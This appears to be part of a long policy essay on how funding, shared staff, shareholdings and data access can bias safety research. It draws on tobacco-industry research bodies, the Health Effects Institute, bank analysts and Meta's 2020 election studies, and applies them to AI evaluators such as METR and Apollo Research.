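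Six researchers with funding from the center testified at government hearings, and all their statements supported the industry's position. The money may have changed their minds, or the industry may have funded or invited people who already agreed with it, but the effect on legislators would have been the same.

An AI developer could repeat this arrangement without bad intentions. It might set up an outside panel for most of its safety grants but let its policy department pay for urgent studies before a hearing. To prevent this, it could send all outside research money through the panel. If some work cannot wait, the developer could label it as commissioned by the company and keep the panel's name off it.

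### One funder with the last word

The settlement closed the center in 1998, but in 2000 Philip Morris set up its External Research Program with a similar structure. Outside reviewers and a scientific advisory board assessed proposals, but an anonymous committee inside the company also had to approve them. Three of the six advisory board members had past ties to the center, and most of the named reviewers had worked with the tobacco industry before.

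Peer review of this kind can remove poor proposals, but the sponsor still chooses among the good ones. If reviewers approve 40 proposals and the company funds 20, it can leave out the ones most likely to harm it and still say truthfully that every project passed peer review. An outsider would need to see the 20 it rejected to detect this. A sponsor that wants to limit its own influence could commit to funding proposals in order of score until the money runs out.

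Philip Morris International tried a more independent structure in 2017, when it pledged nearly $1 billion to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation was a separate legal body, but it had no other funder in its early years, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) examined more than 700 documents and other items from the foundation's first four years.

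The pledge agreement made the money conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction", which mostly means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, which the company sells. Broader measures to reduce tobacco use, such as higher taxes, fell outside this aim. The foundation could therefore choose every project itself and still produce research on the part of the problem that suited its sponsor.

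The original agreement described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company. In 2020 this became "free from improper influence", and a new passage allowed the foundation to exchange information with the company to advance its purpose. Legg and colleagues think this shows the company was exerting influence and reserved the right to do so. The text does not prove this, because any funder and recipient need to talk about budgets and reports, and a ban on all influence would be hard to apply. But "improper" replaces a simple rule with a judgement that the parties to the agreement would usually be the first to make.

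The foundation defended itself by pointing to its separate board, its control over its research agenda and its freedom to publish. It also argued that smokers who cannot or will not quit need less harmful products. That is a serious argument, since a smoker who switches completely may avoid much of the harm. It could be a reason to fund this research, but it doesn't justify letting a cigarette company decide that a foundation with nearly $1 billion would study little else.

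Legg and colleagues found examples of all seven types of "safe" research in their typology of corporate influence. One survey asked smokers about their personal reasons for smoking but not about advertising, and several papers criticised tobacco regulation. However, the researchers searched for these types and had no comparison group, so independent papers on e-cigarettes might contain many of the same arguments. The evidence on the agreement's terms is stronger because it does not depend on classifying papers.

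A foundation can also make the original sponsor harder to identify. University of Bath's *Big tobacco big conflict of interest* reports that some organisations and researchers that the foundation funded failed to disclose their links to it and to Philip Morris International. Each intermediary between a company and a researcher creates another chance for a recipient to name only its immediate funder. Grant agreements can prevent this by requiring recipients to name the original company.

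The company made its last payment in 2023. The foundation, now called Global Action to End Smoking, says it no longer takes tobacco industry money. This ends its dependence on annual payments from the company, but it started under its new name with the company's money and several years of research in the field the company had chosen.

### Sponsors with opposing interests

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is the most promising model for a pooled fund. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry created it in 1980, after amendments to the Clean Air Act made research on the health effects of exhaust necessary. The institute typically receives balanced funding from both, according to its page *HEI Sponsors*.

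Daniel Greenbaum, then president of the Health Effects Institute, described its rules at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors approve the members of the institute's board. The board then appoints a research committee and a review committee without consulting the sponsors. Nobody on the research committee may work for the EPA or the main industry sponsors.

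The sponsors, scientists and environmental groups advise on a research plan every five years. After that, the sponsors have no part in choosing teams, supervising studies or reviewing results. The review committee, which has had no role in the study, writes a commentary on each final report. The institute publishes the report and the commentary whether the findings are positive or negative, and it expects researchers to make their data public. Researchers can also publish in journals without its approval.

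The institute's studies have not all found harm from pollution. In the late 1990s the EPA, industry and Congress called for a new analysis of two studies that linked fine particles to health damage, because the agency was considering a new standard. The institute's reanalysis confirmed the original conclusions. It later funded three large studies of low levels of pollution, covering 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans, and these also found associations with harm. But a study that exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone reported few effects on the heart and blood vessels.

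The institute's president chose these examples, and they reflect well on it. They still include findings unwelcome to an industry that paid about half the cost. Greenbaum also said that the institute writes to regulators and industry advocates when they quote its conclusions selectively. Most funders have no influence over how others use a study, so writing to them is an easy addition to the usual safeguards.

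Outside assessments provide less evidence about the institute's results than its reputation might suggest. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the US Congress's investigative office, examined the institute's structure, the quality and credibility of its research, and whether it had reduced disputes over technical questions. At that time the EPA and 24 vehicle and engine makers funded the institute. It had 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million and had completed four, which is too few to show how a funding design affects results. There is also no comparison like Barnes and Bero's between projects chosen by sponsors and projects chosen by an independent panel.

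The institute probably benefits from having sponsors that want different things. The EPA would have reason to object if the research committee always chose teams that found little harm, and vehicle makers would object if it always chose teams that found a lot of harm. The Center for Indoor Air Research also had several sponsors, but all of them sold cigarettes. A fourth tobacco company joined in 1994, which brought in more money but no sponsor with a reason to object to research that favoured the industry.

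Opposing interests do not guarantee good research, since both sides might prefer to avoid the same question. A carmaker might fear a costly rule, and the agency might fear evidence that an existing rule does little. The institute also depends on both sides continuing to pay. Its *Strategic Plan 2025-2030* (2025) still describes its partnership with the EPA and the vehicle industry as unique. Few other industries have copied the arrangement in more than four decades, perhaps because companies rarely agree to it unless a law makes the research unavoidable.

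Sponsors can keep somewhat more access without controlling publication. According to the EPA, sponsors of the National Environmental Respiratory Center, another jointly funded programme on air pollution, helped plan the research and saw results early, but publications did not need their approval. An outside scientific committee approved the main decisions. Early access may help a company prepare its public response, but it also lets the company point out mistakes.

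### Refusing the money

Some researchers think that no funding arrangement can make tobacco money acceptable. After two posters at a scientific meeting in 2004 acknowledged funding from the Philip Morris program, the society that organised the meeting published a statement against such funding, *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004). Some journals have also stopped accepting research paid for by tobacco companies.

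The evidence for refusing industry money is unusually strong in tobacco research. Bero describes a study of 106 review articles on passive smoking in which an author's affiliation with the tobacco industry was the only factor associated with concluding that passive smoking is harmless, even when the review's quality and peer review status were considered. Reviews that found no harm were about 90 times as likely to have tobacco funding as those that found harm. Here too, the industry may have sought out authors who already doubted the harm.

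Refusing a company's money does not stop it from influencing research by other means. In 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration paid the Institute of Medicine to advise it on supposedly less harmful tobacco products. The committee of 12 experts had no industry members. But Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, found that cigarette companies still gained access to the process. The committee invited them to supply scientific information, and the companies had lawyers vet what they sent. One reviewer of the draft was a lawyer whose firm represented the industry.

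Tan and colleagues say that the committee might have reached the same conclusions without the companies' help, so the case shows only that influence was possible without a payment.

Refusing company money also leaves fewer people to do safety research. If independent funders can pay for 10 research groups and the companies could have paid for another 15, some risks may go unstudied. The case for refusal is strongest when researchers judge a specific company, and weaker when they develop general methods that anyone can test.

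### Where money for AI safety research comes from

AI developers' own grant programmes fall into the first design. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research in its Superalignment team's field, and it chose both the subject and the recipients. OpenAI dissolved the team five months later, so the team could no longer argue inside the company for renewing the grants.

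The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is closer to a pooled fund. The Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from these four companies and several philanthropic donors. Under the launch terms, an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, would administer the fund with advice from a committee that included independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience.

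Including the last group is an important difference from the Health Effects Institute, which keeps its main sponsors' employees off the committee that chooses research. Company experts may know which proposals are technically feasible, but they could give that advice in writing without taking part in the selection. The corporate sponsors compete with one another but share an interest in making advanced AI look manageable. One developer might welcome a study that embarrasses a rival, but none gains from a study that leads to strict limits on all of them. Someone judging the fund today should ask who administers it now, who can veto a project and whether the companies have committed money beyond the current round.

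The Alignment Project brings in funders with a wider range of interests. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI under human control. The project's backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as well as public and philanthropic bodies. Public money gives the fund support that does not depend on selling AI models. But the institute also tests developers' models, which requires their cooperation, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

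METR, the nonprofit evaluator, is the clearest example of refusal. It does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made "at the direction of" those employees. The second restriction covers cases where a wealthy employee asks a charitable fund that holds the money to make the gift. Besides donations, METR has a small income from a contract with the European AI Office, which supervises advanced AI models for the European Union.

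METR's earlier rule was looser. In a forum post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit would still have allowed severe dependence. An evaluator with a budget of $20 million could receive $9 million from employees of one developer and still comply. If those employees took offence and stopped giving, it might have to dismiss many of its staff.

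The stricter rule makes it harder for METR to raise money. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with developers for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research. She also said that rapidly rising pay at AI companies made fundraising a constraint on hiring. METR now turns away gifts from people who understand its work and may sincerely want it to find problems. Some of them would probably have been good donors, but METR can't reliably tell which ones.

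### Donors who own shares in developers

A donor can have a financial stake in a developer without working for it. Early investors in AI companies have become important funders of AI safety research, and employees who sell shares may too. For example, METR's list of supporters includes recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, that fund's main donor, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He has publicly supported a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, so his investments alone do not determine his views on safety.

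A shareholder's gift gives researchers a weaker incentive to avoid findings that hurt the developer than a grant from the developer itself. In a hypothetical case, a foundation owns $400 million of shares in a developer and gives 5% of their value, $20 million, to 20 research groups each year. If one group publishes a report that cuts the share price by 10%, the next year's budget falls to $18 million and each group loses $100,000 on average. A company funding that group directly could withdraw its whole $1 million grant.

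All 20 groups would still have the same small reason to hope the developer does well. The foundation's own staff may feel it more strongly, because they see the whole budget and choose next year's recipients. The foundation could weaken this incentive by selling the shares before it makes grants in the field and investing the proceeds broadly. If the shares are hard to sell, as shares in a private company can be, the foundation could disclose its holding and let a panel without shares choose the grants.

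Anthropic's planned stock market listing could make this form of philanthropy much larger, because it would be easier for employees and early investors to sell shares and give the proceeds away. Evaluators will then have to decide whether a former employee who has sold all their shares still has a conflict of interest as a donor. A waiting period would be easier to apply than a judgement about each person's loyalty. Evaluators could, for instance, accept gifts two years after a donor has left the company and sold their last shares.

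### Free use of models

Evaluators that refuse company money may still accept free tokens, the units by which developers measure and charge for model use. METR does so. On one of its pages, it lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, and says it accepts no compensation for assessing risks. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, mentions "compute credits" from companies.

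Free tokens work like payment in some ways. Suppose an evaluator uses tokens that would cost $900,000 a year at a developer's public price, and each researcher costs the evaluator $300,000 a year. If the developer stops providing the tokens, the evaluator has to dismiss three researchers, raise more money or run fewer tests. The tokens cost the developer less than $900,000, because its public price normally includes a profit. It can therefore make the evaluator dependent more cheaply with tokens than with cash.

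But an evaluator cannot spend tokens on salaries or rent, nobody gets rich from them, and the tests run with them may embarrass the company. Barnes listed free model access among the incentives to which METR is not immune, so METR does not claim that the arrangement is neutral. METR deserves credit for saying so openly, because a rule against "funding from AI companies" would by itself give readers too simple a picture.

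The dependence can grow as tests become longer. A model that works on a programming task for many hours can use far more tokens than one that answers 1,000 short questions, and researchers have to repeat each task several times. If tokens rise from 5% to 40% of an evaluation's total cost, an arrangement that began as a convenience has become a major source of support, even if the agreement has not changed.

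For models already on sale, donors could pay for evaluators' use. An evaluator would then be an ordinary customer, and the developer could no longer reward or punish it by granting or withdrawing free use. However, donors may dislike giving charitable money to some very rich companies. Alternatively, several developers could give tokens to a common body that distributes them to researchers without telling the companies which projects receive them. This would protect the choice of recipients better than it would protect their anonymity, because the companies might still recognise a project from its prompts.

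An evaluator that accepts free tokens from developers can at least publish their value at the public price, by company and year, next to its list of donors. It can also ask for a fixed number of tokens in advance, so that a developer cannot cut the supply halfway through an unfavourable evaluation. Models not yet on sale have no public price, and an evaluator needs the developer's permission to use them even if it pays for every token.

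## Limiting influence through shared staff

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still employ people who used to work for the developer, own its shares or hope to be hired by it. Changing reporting lines does not remove these ties either. At the sanctioned banks, the bias that remained despite the firewall came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement.

A researcher with a joint appointment works for both a company and a university. In a secondment, one organisation temporarily lends a member of staff to another. The table lists these and four other ties, with the evidence that would show that each one affects research.

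| Tie | How it can affect research | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Joint appointment | The researcher avoids questions that might end the company post | Topics or conclusions that change when the post begins and change back after it ends |
| Secondment | The researcher adopts the hosts' view of which risks are serious | Lower risk ratings than those of colleagues who stayed outside and saw the same records |
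| Company shares | A bad finding costs the researcher's household money | Ratings that change with the size of the holding, or after its sale |
| Hope of a future job | The researcher avoids annoying a possible employer | Milder findings about companies that could hire the researcher than about others |
| Former colleagues | The researcher accepts explanations from people they trust | Fewer follow-up questions when the researcher knows the person answering |
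| Friends, partners and relatives | The researcher does not want to harm someone close | A different finding when someone without the tie repeats the work |

People who already think well of a company are more likely to work there, so most of these tests compare either the same person's judgments in different situations or different people's judgments of the same evidence.

### Analysts who cover their possible employers

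The best test of influence through staff again comes from finance. Analysts who forecast banks' earnings may be assessing a future employer, because some banks have research departments that could hire them. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) examined forecasts by 228 such analysts between 1999 and 2006. Each analyst made forecasts in the same year for banks with a research department and for financial companies without one, so a generally optimistic analyst would have been optimistic about both.

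The study left out analysts at the largest brokerage firms, who had less reason to look for a better job, and used their forecasts as a benchmark. Suppose those analysts overestimate a bank's earnings per share by 10 cents on average, and an analyst at a smaller firm overestimates them by 12 cents. The smaller firm's analyst is more optimistic by 2 cents, which is 20% of the benchmark error.

Horton and colleagues looked at each analyst's first and last forecast of the year. A bank's managers would probably like high forecasts early on and a final forecast low enough to beat. The paper cites earlier research which found that companies that beat expectations earn higher overall returns, even though their share price drops when analysts lower their forecasts.

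The results fit this pattern. The percentages in the table compare analysts' forecasts for possible employers with the same analysts' forecasts for other companies, as shares of the benchmark error.

| Period | First forecast of the year | Last forecast of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2006 | 9% more optimistic | 22.6% more pessimistic |
| 1999 to 2002, before the settlement | No significant difference | No significant difference |
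| Change from 1999–2002 to 2004–2006 | 16.8% more optimistic | 15.5% more pessimistic |

When the researchers pooled both sets of forecasts, the analysts showed no significant shift from optimism to pessimism about companies that could not hire them. The result also held when the study compared only banks with and without research departments.

The early optimism is better established than the late pessimism, which is significant only at the 10% level on this measure. When the study expressed the errors as a percentage of the share price, the last forecasts for possible employers were on average slightly more optimistic, and they became more pessimistic only after adjustment for differences between companies and analysts. The sums were also small. In a matched sample the late pessimism reached 78.8%, which Horton and colleagues equate to about four cents on a dollar.

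They then examined 468 analysts who had changed firms. Analysts whose last forecasts for possible employers were pessimistic were more likely to move to a larger, more prestigious firm. Neither pessimism about other companies nor early optimism was linked to such moves. But the data identified brokerage firms only by a code, so the study could not show that anyone moved to a bank they had favoured with a pessimistic forecast.

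Two studies that Horton and colleagues cite did track which employers people moved to. Lourie found that analysts who left the profession had given more optimistic recommendations and higher price targets to the companies that later hired them, although their earnings forecasts showed no systematic bias. Cornaggia and colleagues found that credit rating analysts began to rate their future employers more favourably before they moved. Together, the three studies are good evidence that hoping for a job can affect published judgements.

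### Whether closing one route strengthens another

The pattern appeared only after the bank settlement, which suggests that a firewall against one kind of influence can strengthen another. Horton and colleagues attribute this to the job market. The settlement stopped banks from using investment banking fees to pay for research. Banks cut their research spending by more than 40% from its 2000 level, employed 15% to 20% fewer analysts and reduced pay by a third or more. With fewer good jobs available, analysts had more reason to please anyone who might offer one.

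The study supports this explanation only in part. It left out the largest brokerage firms, and the settlement applied mainly to large banks, so most of the analysts probably did not work behind the strict firewall. The study shows that flattery of possible employers increased elsewhere in the profession at a time when jobs were scarce, but not that analysts whom a firewall stopped from pleasing clients began to please future employers instead.

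The end of the internet boom could also have weakened the job market even without the settlement. Horton and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, reduced competition between analysts, by excluding companies that fewer analysts covered after the settlement. The results were similar, although the increase in late pessimism was again barely significant.

This result is compatible with the fall in affiliation bias at the sanctioned banks, because the two studies measured different biases in mostly different analysts. It suggests that a unit's budget needs protection when a firewall is set up. If an AI developer separates its safety unit from the product side and then cuts the unit's budget, the unit's researchers will start looking for other jobs, many of them on the product side or at competitors.

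Rapidly rising pay at AI companies now gives evaluators' staff a reason to leave even when their jobs are secure. The evaluator METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI laboratories, which weakens its staff's incentive to please a developer that might hire them. But base salary excludes shares, which at a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary.

### Ties in AI research

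OpenAI has three part-time "economists in residence", who also hold posts at Northwestern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the Wharton School. They lead their own work and contribute to the company's research. As established academics, they could probably lose the OpenAI post without losing their livelihood, which makes them more independent than full-time staff. But if they lost the post, they might lose access to data that few other economists can get. One of them co-directs a Wharton programme on people and AI, so the tie to OpenAI could matter to colleagues there who have no contract with the company.

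OpenAI also has visiting researchers who are doctoral students at MIT, Berkeley and Harvard Business School. Students are more exposed to company influence than professors, because the same company can provide the data for a thesis and a job after it. OpenAI's list of these collaborators includes no conflict of interest rules, although universities usually have their own. A simple check would be to record each person's research plans before the appointment and see two years later which projects they had dropped.

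People also move between developers and evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI after a reported dispute over its economic research and is now on METR's technical staff. Korbak and Balesni, two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, had moved the other way. In July 2025 Korbak worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, and both later joined OpenAI.

When researchers move between AI developers and outside organisations, the direction of any bias is hard to predict. A former employee may be lenient towards friends or harsh towards a company that treated them badly. Someone who hopes for a job at a developer may play down flaws or work harder to find them, since safety teams hire for that skill.

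Shares create a more predictable incentive, even if the researcher doesn't own them. Suppose an evaluator's husband works for a developer and holds shares worth $2 million. If her report delays a launch and the shares fall by 3%, the household loses $60,000. She has no account with the developer and has never worked there, and a form that asks only about her own investments would not reveal her husband's shares.

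Giving shares away later removes only part of this incentive. An employee who has pledged half of their shares to charity still wants the company to do well, because the charity will then receive more. If the employee cares a great deal about that charity, the pledge may hardly change the incentive.

Evaluators can also develop ties by working inside a developer. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal systems. That is enough time to learn how such systems work, but probably not to become part of the team. The assessors who will have access to some of OpenAI's internal systems may develop closer ties if they stay for a year or more. Their employers could limit this by rotating them, though each replacement would need time to learn the systems.

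An evaluator can also have ties to developers as an organisation. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR continued to support AI companies in developing their safety policies. This work may improve the policies, but it could make it awkward for METR to report later that a policy it helped to write does not work. Assigning the assessment to METR staff who did not give the advice would help a little, and having another evaluator do it would help more.

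### What the conflict of interest rules cover

In the public summary of its policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible when it assesses companies, and to disclosing in its reports any that remain. A longer policy contains the details. Disclosure in the report lets readers see a conflict next to the finding it may have affected. If METR only published a general list of staff interests on a website, readers would have to work out who assessed what.

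Apollo Research's rule is more specific, since it requires recusal (taking a person off work in which they have a conflict) for financial interests. Apollo describes its published rules as only some details of its internal policy. They do not cover partners, friends or waiting periods between jobs, or specify who decides whether an interest counts. It is unclear from these rules whether $500 in a technology fund is enough to require recusal, or whether a partner's shares count.

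Medical research has more precise rules on holdings. The Mayo Clinic counts shares, options and warrants in public and private companies, including those held by a spouse, domestic partner or dependent children. It exempts mutual funds whose investments the staff member does not control. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* sets a $5,000 threshold for shares in a company related to the researcher's work. It applies the same threshold to funds that specialise in healthcare, because their value can rise and fall with the industry under study.

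An evaluator could adopt the Mayo Clinic's definition of a household and RAND's treatment of specialised funds. A fund that invests mainly in AI companies and chipmakers would then count, while an ordinary pension fund would not. In the example above, the household would have to report the husband's $2 million. A household with $5,000 of shares would lose only $150 from the same fall in price, which is unlikely to influence anyone.

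RAND also requires researchers to disclose all pay from the previous 12 months, including payments from a former employer. A researcher who left a company 13 months ago would therefore have no salary from that company to report, though any shares they had kept could still count. MIT (2017) adds together the pay, sponsored travel and shares a researcher receives from the same company, so that several small benefits are not overlooked. It advises researchers who are unsure to disclose.

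Personal relationships are harder to define. Apart Research, which works on AI safety, requires all staff to disclose romantic or sexual relationships that create an actual or perceived conflict of interest. Managers must report a relationship with someone in their reporting line within 48 hours of its beginning. The policy deals mainly with workplace relationships, so it would need clearer wording to cover a partner who works at a developer. Close friendships are even harder to define, and few people would want to report them formally. An evaluator could instead ask its staff before each assessment whether they would find it difficult to publish a damaging finding about anyone involved.

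### The case for letting people move

People who have worked at a developer know which records exist, which teams disagree and which tests staff tend to rush before a launch. An outsider may spend weeks asking for a document that a former employee could request by name. Former staff can also recognise an evasive answer. A team of assessors with no developer experience would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it might miss the most serious problems.

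A ban on movement between developers and evaluators would also shrink an already small group of experts. Suppose an evaluator has 12 researchers, and two have recently come from each of three developers. It would lose six people if it barred all recent developer staff, but only two for each assessment if it just kept researchers away from their own former employer. Developers would lose as well, since a safety researcher who has worked for an evaluator may bring stricter habits into the company.

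The usefulness of former employees is a strong argument against a general ban on involving them, but a weaker one against recusal. An evaluator assessing OpenAI can interview a former OpenAI employee at the start about where to look, and leave the tests, the risk rating and the conclusions to others. If the former employee later sees the draft, the evaluator should keep their comments on file so that a reviewer can see whether the comments made the conclusions milder or harsher.

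### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What it cuts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some time and privacy | No tie, but readers can allow for it | Everything it discloses |
| Recusal | The person's expertise on that assessment | Direct influence on the finding | Influence through colleagues |
| Waiting period | Fewer recruits, or pay for people who cannot yet start | The prospect of a quick move, or recent loyalties | Friendships and jobs planned further ahead |
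| Sale of shares | Taxes and lost gains; private shares may be hard to sell | The financial stake | Loyalty, friendships and hopes of a job |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, but its value is easily overrated. A reader who learns that an assessor once worked for the developer cannot tell how much to discount the finding, if at all. Disclosure also depends on people reporting their ties, which many social media researchers failed to do. It works best as a basis for other measures, because an evaluator has to know about a tie before it can recuse anyone.

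For an evaluator with several qualified people, recusal probably gives the most protection for the effort involved. It has to cover drafts and internal discussions as well as the tests, or the recused person can still influence colleagues. Recusal may be impossible in a team of three. The evaluator could then disclose the tie, let the person take part and ask another organisation to check the rating.

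An evaluator can fairly easily make new recruits wait before assessing a former employer, since it can give them other work. Stopping staff from later joining a developer they have assessed is harder. A one-year ban would reduce the temptation that Horton and colleagues studied, but some good candidates would refuse to work for the evaluator. California, where several large AI developers are based, also generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from taking another job. A milder rule would forbid job talks with a developer during an assessment and require staff to report any approach from it immediately. The evaluator could then recuse them before the talks went further.

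Selling shares removes the financial stake completely, so it suits people who lead assessments or approve the final rating. If they cannot find a buyer, they can recuse themselves instead. In-house safety researchers have more difficulty avoiding a stake because their employer often pays them partly in shares. A developer could pay them the same total amount in cash. Taking the shares away without replacing their value would make safety work less attractive than product work.

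The studies of AI research described earlier count industry ties, but none measures whether a job move or a shareholding changes a safety finding. Evaluators could begin to collect the necessary data with little extra work. Before a team discusses an assessment, each member would record a risk rating and any ties to the developer. The evaluator would keep these ratings and record any jobs the members later took. As in the study of bank analysts, it could then compare each person's ratings of companies that might hire them with their ratings of companies that would not. The second group might include developers in countries where the assessor could not or would not work. With perhaps ten assessments a year, several evaluators would have to pool their records for some years before the comparison could detect any but a very large effect.

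## Limiting influence through data, models and scope

AI developers hold the logs, training records and unreleased models, so they largely decide which questions anyone else can answer about them. Even researchers who refuse a company's money and keep its former staff away from their work may still be able to study only what the company gives them.

Suppose a foundation pays a university to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful advice to distressed users. The developer supplies a million conversations but leaves out those longer than 30 minutes because they contain more personal details. Long conversations make up a fifth of all conversations, and the chatbot gives harmful advice in 8% of them, compared with 1% of short ones. The true rate is therefore 2.4%, but the university reports 1%. The omission makes the chatbot look safer than it is, even though the foundation has no stake in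 the result, the researchers made no mistake, and the developer had a respectable reason for leaving the data out.

OpenAI's offer in December 2025 of up to $2 million for outside research on AI and well-being drew a similar objection. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, point out that the grants for mental health studies ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. Their main criticism, which larger grants would not have met, is that OpenAI withheld its records of how people use its products. They go too far in claiming that such underfunded studies inevitably produce inconclusive results, since a small study can detect a large effect. But it cannot show how common a problem is among ChatGPT's users if only OpenAI can see what those users write.

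### What to settle before the research begins

A company that supplies data for a study has to make several choices that can change the result. Researchers have the best chance of influencing these choices before the study starts, because they can still decline to take part and nobody knows yet which terms would favour the company.

| Choice | How it can favour the company | Terms that limit this |
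|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agreement leaves out the most awkward questions | Researchers can propose questions, and their report lists any the company refused |
| Period | The dates exclude early warnings or later damage | Researchers can follow evidence beyond the dates |
| Completeness | The company supplies a selection of the records | Both sides agree on a search rule, and researchers can test what is missing |
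| Raw or processed records | Company staff merge categories or remove details | Researchers get raw records, or the processing code and a raw sample |
| Time allowed | Researchers have to stop before they can check their findings | A minimum period starts when the last records arrive |
| Who runs the analysis | Company staff can choose between methods after seeing results | Researchers run it themselves, or fix the code in advance and watch staff run it |

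Completeness is the hardest of these to judge from the records alone, so researchers need a second source to compare them with. If a developer says it has supplied every incident report from a year, researchers can collect 50 incidents from that year that staff mentioned in meetings or messages. If only 35 of the 50 appear in the reports, about 30% of incidents may be missing.

### How a tobacco company measured smoke at work

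In the early 1990s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was considering limits on smoking at work, but most data on exposure to second-hand smoke came from homes. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, drew up research plans in 1991 to discourage a ban. According to *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which examined about 500 documents, one proposal was to collect data showing that exposure in the typical workplace was too low to be a significant risk.

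A chemist at R.J. Reynolds proposed such a study in 1992 to the industry's Center for Indoor Air Research. The center approved about $1.2 million without asking its scientific board to review the project. It paid R.J. Reynolds $360,000 for equipment, fieldwork and laboratory analysis. It also paid $480,000 to a marketing research firm that often worked for the company, to recruit participants. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, received $350,000 to check the quality of the data, interpret the data and report the results. Roger Jenkins, a chemist at Oak Ridge, became the study's lead author.

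The 1,564 participants, all non-smokers, wore one air pump at work and another for the rest of the day. They also noted how many cigarettes people smoked near them. The published paper concluded that exposure in homes with smoking was two to four times as high as in workplaces with smoking.

This result depended partly on the study's definition of a "smoking workplace", which included workplaces that allowed smoking only in designated areas, and even those where the participant saw nobody smoke. The median nicotine level was 6.5 times as high in workplaces without restrictions as in those with designated areas, so combining the two made smoking at work look less harmful.

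The paper also answered a different question from OSHA's. OSHA needed to know how much smoke exposure a workplace ban would prevent. Suppose a woman spends 8 hours a day at work and 16 at home, and the air is equally smoky in both places. Two thirds of her exposure comes from home, but a workplace ban would remove the other third. If her colleague lives with non-smokers, the ban would remove all of his exposure.

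The reanalysis used the study's own figures to show that, among people who lived with smokers, those who also worked around smoke had about twice the total exposure of those who did not. Among people from non-smoking homes, those who worked around smoke had more than ten times the total exposure of those who did not. R.J. Reynolds could therefore get a useful result through definitions and comparisons alone, without falsifying any measurements.

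The center also influenced how Jenkins presented the results. After he testified to OSHA in January 1995, a team of the center's scientists recommended changes, all of which appeared in his later comments to the agency. The data he submitted from the completed study left out the participants' cigarette counts. He told the hearing that he was sceptical of such self-reported observations, but in 1999 he co-wrote a paper that used them and found that the number of cigarettes affected exposure.

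Jenkins did object to some of what the industry gave him. In 1993 he complained that the recruiters had found too few people who both lived and worked with smokers. The center then spent another $440,000 to add four cities to the original 12.

Jenkins (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, accused his critics of investigating poorly or selecting facts deliberately. He wrote that he had explained the role of R.J. Reynolds and the recruiting firm to OSHA in at least 1,000 words, and that the first paper described each organisation's tasks and named the funder. He had presented an analysis of workplace smoking restrictions at an OSHA workshop in 1997, and the study's database had been public since at least 2000. His critics had also mentioned a judge who barred him from relying on the study in a trial, but not another judge who rejected a similar objection less than six months later.

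These are good answers to the charge that Jenkins hid the company's fieldwork and laboratory analysis. They are less convincing on the design, which the paper credited to Oak Ridge although internal records show that R.J. Reynolds controlled it. Jenkins has a point about timing, because OSHA did not withdraw its proposed rule until 2001 and could have used the 1997 analysis. But the industry had wanted the study for the earlier hearing, when outsiders could not yet check the full data. Publishing data lets others correct a misleading analysis, but a regulator may have already decided by then.

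### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election had much better terms. They took no pay from Meta, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers. But Meta's staff handled the users' raw data. Outsiders can ask only for records they know exist, and Meta's staff knew the company's systems far better than the academics did.

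Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and academics. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics could publish freely on this project, but Meta had no obligation to allow another one.

One of the experiments replaced the usual algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which made the algorithm look helpful. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the usual feed, so the experiment had not tested the algorithm under normal conditions.

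Such a change can reverse a result. Suppose the algorithm normally shows 10 untrustworthy posts in every 100, emergency measures cut this to 6, and a chronological feed shows 8. Researchers running an experiment during the emergency would find that the algorithm reduces exposure to untrustworthy posts, although it normally increases exposure.

The researchers acknowledged that Meta's changes could have affected their results. Both groups used the platform at the same time, so the comparison still describes what they saw during those months, but it does not show how the algorithm behaves in an ordinary month. An access agreement could address this by requiring the company to give researchers a dated list of all relevant product changes before they interpret the results.

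### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

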